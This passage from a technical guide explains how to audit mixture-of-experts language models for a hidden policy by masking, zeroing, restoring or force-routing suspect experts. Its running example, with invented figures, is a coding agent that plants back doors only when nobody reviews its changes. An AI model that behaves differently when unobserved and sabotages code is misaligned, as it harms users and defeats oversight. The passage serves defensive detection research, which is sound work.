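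Mixing ordinary data into the fine-tuning weakened the traces. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 40,000 narrow samples mixed with different amounts of web text. Adding just 4,000 web samples reduced the traces significantly. With equal amounts of narrow and web data, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5, where 2 means identifying only the core topic. Part of the reduction may reflect weaker learning, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, which learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace.

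A clear trace is therefore good evidence of narrow training, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model has no misaligned policy learned from varied data. Most of the planted behaviors in safety research come from narrow fine-tuning, so the method may be worse at finding a policy that arose during ordinary training than its success on planted behaviors suggests.

Minder and colleagues compared whole hidden states in dense models, and nobody seems to have published an expert-by-expert version. Their method could fail on a mixture-of-experts model if the misaligned policy is confined to one expert. If the router never selects the changed expert on random text, that expert can't alter the hidden states there, so any trace would have to come from attention, the routers or other experts.

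Feeding the same hidden states to both versions of each expert avoids this problem because it also tests experts that the router leaves out. The auditor could average the difference vectors for one expert and translate them into words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates such differences another way. It estimates how a shift at one layer would change the final hidden state, and applies this to backdoor detection in whole models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to explain activations in words, and tests it on six models fine-tuned on narrow harmful advice. Neither method has been tested on a single expert's output.

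### Reading what the suspects respond to

For each suspect expert, the auditor collects the tokens where the expert's contribution is largest, with enough preceding text to include relevant evidence from much earlier. The auditor also needs a random sample of the other tokens the expert processes, since extreme cases can mislead about what it usually does. If an expert never runs, the auditor can instead look for the tokens where it came closest to being selected, because these resemble whatever would activate it.

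A good comparison holds the obvious feature constant. To generate a description of an expert, Lasy and colleagues show a language model passages that all contain the same feature, including some where the router selects the expert and some where it doesn't. If a suspect expert runs on only some mentions of code review, comparing those passages with the others may reveal the cue.

An expert that receives few tokens can look specialized by chance. Thirty tokens can fall into at most 30 of 5,000 vocabulary clusters, so even a random sample of that size would look very different from the layer's average. Herbst and colleagues correct for this by simulating an expert that receives the same number of tokens at random, and an auditor should do the same before treating a narrow pattern as real specialization.

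A suspect expert gets top priority if it responds to signs of missing oversight in varied wording and formats, especially if it changed during a recent training stage. It might still have a harmless function, such as helping the model describe its permissions accurately. If the passages suggest such a function, the auditor can lower the expert's priority but shouldn't rule it out, because automatic labels easily miss rare uses. Herbst and colleagues advise treating labels as tentative and testing them with interventions.

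## Testing a suspect expert by ablation and forced routing

Routing logs and checkpoint comparisons can give an investigator reason to suspect an expert, but they can't show that a behavior depends on it. Testing that requires changing what the expert does and seeing whether the behavior changes. Most of these tests need some inputs on which the model misbehaves, but forced routing doesn't, so an investigator can also use it to look for misbehavior that nobody has seen yet.

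### Five interventions

| Intervention | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the router score | The expert drops out, the next-ranked expert replaces it, and the gate weights change | The number of experts that run |
| Zeroing the output | The expert's contribution disappears | The other selected experts and their gate weights |
| Substituting an average output | The expert returns the same vector on every token | The selected experts and all gate weights |
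| Restoring weights from an earlier checkpoint | The function that the expert computes | The router and all other parameters |
| Forced routing | The expert runs on tokens where the router would have left it out, usually displacing another expert | The expert's parameters and the hidden state it receives |

The last column applies only to the layer and token where the investigator intervenes. The change also affects later layers and tokens, where the routers may select different experts.

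Restoring the expert's earlier weights is the most direct test of whether the learned change lies in that expert. The old expert may fit poorly with the later model, so the investigator should also restore other experts that changed by a similar amount and compare the results.

### Masking changes several things at once

Suppose a router gives experts A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, selects the top two and rescales their weights to sum to one. A gets a gate weight of 0.625 and B gets 0.375. If an investigator masks A, the router selects B and C instead, with weights of 0.667 and 0.333. The layer has lost A, gained C and increased B's weight by 78 percent. If the misbehavior stops, any of these changes could be the reason.

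Zeroing A's output leaves B's gate weight at 0.375 and C unselected. But the layer then loses 62.5 percent of its total gate weight, which may produce a hidden state unlike any the later layers received in training.

The result also depends on whether the investigator removes A before or after the softmax. OLMoE doesn't rescale the selected weights, so B and C get weights of 0.6 and 0.3 if the investigator masks A before the softmax, but 0.3 and 0.15 if the investigator removes it afterward. The phrase "we masked the expert" could describe either method.

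A cleaner comparison is to give C the weight that A had and keep B's weight the same, so that only one expert changes. Tian and colleagues did this when they compared selected experts with their closest alternatives. If masking, zeroing and this weight-matched replacement all stop the behavior, the loss of A is the most likely explanation.

Zero and average outputs also differ in how far they move the model from its normal state. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such interventions on a common scale for single neurons in dense models. Suppose a neuron in the suspect expert has an activation of 4 when nobody will review a change and 2 on a matched input where somebody will. The midpoint is $m = 3$ and the difference is $\Delta = 2 - 4 = -2$. Setting the activation to $v$ has a dose of

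$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

The neuron's intact value of 4 has a dose of 1, and its matched value of 2 has a dose of −1. Setting the neuron to zero has a dose of −3, which moves it twice as far from its intact value as changing the context would. A dataset average may fall anywhere on this scale, depending on the texts. The most informative substitute is usually the expert's output on a matched input without the cue.

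The router doesn't select a well-isolated expert on the matched input, so that expert contributes nothing there and another runs in its place. Masking therefore comes closest to what the model normally does outside the narrow context, which makes it a good first test for a rarely selected expert despite its side effects.

### Forcing the expert to run elsewhere

Forced routing raises an expert's score until the router selects it, but the size of the increase also determines its gate weight. In the example above, D needs an increase of just over $\ln(0.3/0.05) = 1.79$ to displace B, which gives it a weight of about 0.375. *Routes of Reasoning* sets the forced expert's score slightly above the highest score, which would give D a weight of about 0.5. An increase of 8 would give it a weight of 0.997, so D would almost completely determine the layer's output.

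In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) used an increase of 8 in most of their experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each layer, they found the expert that most often ranked first on tokens expressing a concept or format, then forced new tokens through these experts across many layers. As a control, they used the same increase to force tokens through one random expert per layer.

Athmaram and colleagues changed what a model wrote by forcing a token through different experts. The token was a colon in Python code, which normally introduces a type, and they routed it through the experts used for colons in clock times. The share of digits in the continuation rose from 9 to 79 percent, compared with 2 percent when they routed the colon through random experts.

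Forcing a topic had a much weaker effect. Experts chosen from Chinese religious words raised the probability of English religious words to 7.1 times the level with random experts, but only from 0.12 to 0.83 percent, and the generated text changed little. An investigator would have missed this effect by looking only at the text, or overestimated its importance by looking only at the relative change in probability.

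The difference probably arises because digits make further digits more likely. Forcing the route for only the first token raised the share of digits to 21 percent, and forcing it for the first four tokens raised it to 60 percent. A partly written back door might likewise make the rest of it more likely, so besides forcing the suspect expert for a whole reply, an investigator should force it for only a few tokens and check whether the behavior continues afterward.

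Gate weight accounts for part of these effects. An expert that ranks first normally has a weight of about 0.42 in this model, but the increase of 8 raised it to about 0.96. When Athmaram and colleagues set the religion experts' weights to 0.42 before rescaling, religious words were 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At 0.125, the effect disappeared. Random experts didn't produce the effect at any weight tested, so which expert is used also matters.

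The same increase had a different effect in OLMoE, which doesn't rescale its weights. It raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98, and forcing the clock-time experts produced no extra digits. After Athmaram and colleagues restored the original total, the share of digits rose from 4 to 28 percent. A negative result from forced routing may therefore come from a distorted layer output. An investigator should try several gate weights, including those the suspect expert receives in the narrow context, and use random experts with the same weights as controls.

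### A full design

These invented numbers show what a convincing ablation result would look like for the coding agent:

| Condition | Back doors when nobody reviews | Back doors when somebody reviews | Tasks solved when nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 60% | 2% | 85% |
| Suspect masked | 12% | 2% | 83% |
| Matched control experts masked | 55% | 2% | 82% |

The second column of percentages gives the base rate. In the intact model, the narrow context raises the rate 58 percentage points above this base. Masking the suspect expert cuts that increase to 10 points, a fall of 83 percent, whereas masking the control experts cuts it by only 9 percent. The agent still solves its tasks, so a general inability to write code doesn't explain the drop in back doors.

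Control sets should contain as many experts as the suspect set, in the same layers. They should match the suspects' traffic within the narrow context, preferably on the same tokens. Matching only overall traffic is not enough, because a control may be as rarely used overall as a suspect but never run in the narrow context. Masking that control would change nothing there, so almost any suspect would look important by comparison. The controls should also match the suspects' gate weights and the norms of their contributions.

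*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) suggests another useful control. It searched for the experts needed to answer a particular factual question. Removing those experts did much more damage than removing random ones, while removing experts that the same search had found for a different question did only slightly more damage than random removal. For the coding agent, the equivalent control is to remove experts that the same search finds for an unrelated behavior.

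Results can also depend on what the investigator measures. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested this in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* using Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They chose six groups of 16 experts associated with languages or abilities, and fixed their hypotheses before masking any experts. A group counted as a module if masking it affected its own domain more than masking random groups did, and affected no other domain more than a third as much as its own.

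Only the Arabic group passed the conservative statistical rule that Salomone and colleagues used. Masking it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80, above the threshold of 0.64 set by random groups, and raised the loss on English by 0.43. The mathematics group looked selective when they measured the likelihood of correct solutions, but masking it lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics problems and 11 points on general exam questions. Masking the code group made code text harder to predict but did not change accuracy on programming tasks, although the test had only 60 problems.

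The makeup of the groups may partly explain why so few passed. Salomone and colleagues appear to have masked the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, which would mix relevant experts with unrelated ones that have the same numbers in other layers. Their study is still a good reason to use more than one measure, and to fix the measures and the pass mark in advance.

Tests for a hidden policy should measure both single answers and free generation. Single answers, such as a choice between a safe and an unsafe patch, take little compute and are easy to score. Free generation shows whether the agent carries out a deception, and it runs experts that may be idle while the model reads a prompt, as Wang and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b. The investigator should repeat the generation with several random seeds and draw several control sets. An investigator who deliberately trained the behavior into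 the model also needs several training runs.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose no back door appears in 200 replies after ablation. The upper end of the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is then

$$\frac{1.96^2}{200+1.96^2} \approx 1.9\%.$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1.9 percent, or 19 back doors per thousand unreviewed changes. (The $3/n$ rule used earlier for routing logs gives 1.5 percent because it is a one-sided bound.) Lowering the upper bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,800 replies without a back door.

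These figures assume independent replies. If an investigator samples ten replies to each of 20 prompts, and replies to the same prompt are always alike, the 200 replies amount to 20 trials and the upper limit is 16 percent. Using more prompts is usually better than sampling more replies to each prompt.

The number of control sets also limits the conclusion. By chance alone, a suspect would have a larger effect than all 19 randomly drawn control sets one time in 20. An investigator who tested all 1,024 experts in OLMoE and corrected for that many tests would need 20,479 control sets to reach the same standard by ranking alone. Finding a few suspects with one set of prompts and then testing them with new prompts takes much less computation.

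### Counting the search

OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, which gives

$$16 \times 64 = 1{,}024 \quad\text{single ablations and}\quad \frac{1{,}024 \times 1{,}023}{2} = 523{,}776 \quad\text{pairs.}$$

With 200 replies per test, ablating each of the 1,024 experts alone takes 204,800 replies, which is feasible for a small model. Ablating every pair takes about 105 million replies, and there are about 178 million groups of three. Testing each expert at a 5 percent significance level would also produce about 51 false positives.

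An investigator can narrow the search by leaving out experts that never run in the replies where the model misbehaves, since masking them changes nothing there. Most of a model's experts run during a long reply, so this step helps most if the investigator can identify the few tokens where the behavior begins. The investigator can also test only pairs of suspects from the earlier audit, and a list of 20 suspects has only 190 pairs.

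Gradients can rank the remaining experts cheaply. With $\delta$ again standing for the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, zeroing expert $i$ on one token changes the loss on the misbehaving reply by approximately

$$-g_i\,\delta\cdot E_i(h).$$

One backward pass gives this estimate for every selected expert on every token. A large positive value means removing the expert would make the misbehavior less likely. The estimate assumes a small change, so it can miss thresholds and interactions between experts. The investigator should therefore confirm the leading candidates by ablation.

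If an earlier checkpoint lacks the behavior, the investigator can also test experts in groups by restoring them to their earlier versions. Restoring one whole layer of experts at a time takes 16 tests in OLMoE. If restoring one layer removes the behavior, six more tests can find a single responsible expert in that layer by halving the set of candidates each time. This method fails if two experts can each sustain the behavior alone, because restoring either one leaves the other in place. In that case, the investigator can restore all the experts, then put the later versions back one at a time to see which ones bring the behavior back.

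### Compensation by the rest of the model

An ablation may have little effect because other components make up for the loss, which researchers call *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer caused another to have a larger effect on the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to single attention heads across ordinary pretraining text, though the repair was incomplete and noisy.

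Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation. In four dense models judging whether statements were true, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Many later neurons and other directions already opposed those neurons in the intact model. When they weakened those neurons' signal, the opposition weakened in proportion. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 responded roughly linearly, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. They chose these directions for the words they promoted or suppressed, so the proportions may not hold for the whole model.

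This matters when an investigator interprets a small effect. Suppose an expert adds 5 units to the score for planting a back door, and a later component always subtracts two fifths of whatever the expert adds. Removing the expert then lowers the score by only 3 units, even though the expert contributed 5 and no backup component has switched on.

Reducing the expert's contribution in steps, for example to 75, 50, 25 and 0 percent, can help distinguish the two explanations. A steady fall in the score suggests a standing counterweight, while a fall followed by a recovery suggests a backup that activates once the signal is weak enough. The evidence for linear counterweights comes from dense models, so nobody knows how common they are among experts.

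Mixture-of-experts models can also compensate through routing, because ablating an expert changes the hidden states that later routers receive. To test for this, the investigator can feed the ablated model a misbehaving reply from the intact model and measure the reply's probability twice, once with later layers routing freely and once with those layers forced to use the experts that the intact model selected. If the reply becomes unlikely only under forced routing, a change in later routing was probably compensating for the missing expert.

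### Damage that only breaks the output

If the investigator scores replies only as "back door" or "no back door", an ablation that makes the agent incoherent would count as a success. The investigator needs at least three categories: misbehavior, competent honest work and failed work.

Preserved ability is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models tolerate many ablations. Engmann and colleagues zeroed up to seven of the eight active experts on single tokens in OLMoE. This raised the average loss by at most 0.083 in the five layers they tested among the first ten. They argue that expert pruning, which removes experts to make a model smaller, often works because of this tolerance. In such layers, almost any rule for choosing which experts to remove looks harmless.

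Averages can also hide serious damage on a few tokens. In OLMoE's last layer, removing seven experts raised the loss by 0.431 on average. The median increase was below 0.02, but the loss rose by at least 2.6 on the worst-affected 5 percent of tokens. If a deception begins on one of those tokens, an ablation could disrupt it while leaving average performance almost unchanged.

Uncertain tokens are especially sensitive to routing. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* replaced the selected experts at one token in one layer with 32 sampled alternatives of the same size and let the rest of the model run normally. The tokens came from correct solutions to mathematics problems. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, among tokens to which the alternatives gave an average probability of at most 50 percent, the original selection was the best of the 33 only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent expected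 by chance. The best alternative raised the average probability of these tokens from 40 to 61 percent.

These figures show that a different set of experts can easily change an uncertain word, but they don't measure how much a better router would gain, because picking the best of 33 afterwards guarantees some improvement. A single changed word may redirect the whole reply, which is another reason to mask control experts on the same tokens as the suspect.

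### An expert that only carries the trigger signal

Removing an expert may stop the misbehavior because the model can no longer detect the narrow context that triggers it. The expert might signal that nobody will review a change, while later components determine how the model responds. Routing tokens to the expert in other contexts could then produce the misbehavior too, so ablation and forced routing together don't rule out the possibility that the policy is in those later components.

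To test whether the expert carries information about the context, the investigator can ask the agent a harmless question that depends on that information, such as whether its change needs approval. If masking the expert makes the agent answer wrongly, the expert probably carries the information. If the agent still answers correctly but stops planting back doors, the expert probably affects what the agent does with the information. The investigator should ask the question in a separate copy of the conversation, since asking it could change the agent's behavior.

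The investigator should also express the context in different ways, because an expert may respond to a line in a settings file but not to a colleague's remark that the reviewer is on leave. If masking the expert stops back doors only when the cue is in the settings file, the policy itself lies elsewhere. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* used a similarly demanding test of whether a model could still answer a question in any language. In GLM-4.5-Air, the paper's method removed the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions.

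### A policy spread over many experts

Ablating a single expert can miss a policy of this kind. When Athmaram and colleagues masked one naturally selected religion expert, the probability of religious words fell by only 0.09 percentage points more than when they masked a matched control, and the 95 percent interval included zero. But forcing experts across all the middle layers had a much larger effect than forcing only the few experts shared by the concept's Chinese and English words, so the effect of forced routing seems to have come from many layers together.

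Lower-ranked experts can also matter as a group. In two of three OLMoE layers, Tian and colleagues found that replacing the seven lower-ranked experts did more damage than replacing the top-ranked one. An investigator who tested only the expert with the largest gate weight could miss most of a policy's parameters.

The investigator can rank the suspects and remove the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, comparing each step with random sets of the same size. A gradual fall in the behavior suggests that many experts contribute. If the behavior holds steady and then drops suddenly, the experts were probably redundant. Running the test separately in early, middle and late layers also helps. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) did this for experts specific to one language and also scored the other languages.

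If removing the policy requires ablating more experts, the ablation is more likely to include experts that the model uses for ordinary tasks, and it becomes harder to tell whether it removed the policy or damaged the model.

### What each pattern of results implies

In this table, "removal" means masking or zeroing, and each effect is larger than that of the matched controls except where noted.

| Result | What it implies for isolation |
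|---|---|
| The expert seldom runs elsewhere, removal and earlier weights both end the behavior, ability survives, and forcing produces the behavior on other inputs | Strong evidence for isolation |
| Removal and earlier weights end the behavior, but forcing doesn't produce it elsewhere | The expert is necessary and contains learned changes, but probably needs a signal from earlier layers |
| Removal ends the behavior, but earlier weights don't | The learned change is probably in the router or another component |
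| Masking ends the behavior, but zeroing doesn't | The replacement expert or the new gate weights may be responsible |
| Zeroing ends the behavior, but masking doesn't | Another expert can take over, or zeroing damages the layer's output |
| Removal ends the behavior, but so does removing matched controls, or the replies become incoherent | No evidence for isolation |
| Removal ends the behavior, and the model no longer recognizes the context | The expert probably carries the trigger signal, and the policy may lie elsewhere |
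| Single removals do little, but removing a set ends the behavior | The policy is spread over the set, or its members back each other up |
| Forcing raises the probability of misbehavior but doesn't change the text | The expert contributes to the behavior but isn't sufficient by itself |
| No removal has an effect, including removal of sets | Evidence against isolation in the tested experts, unless other components compensate |
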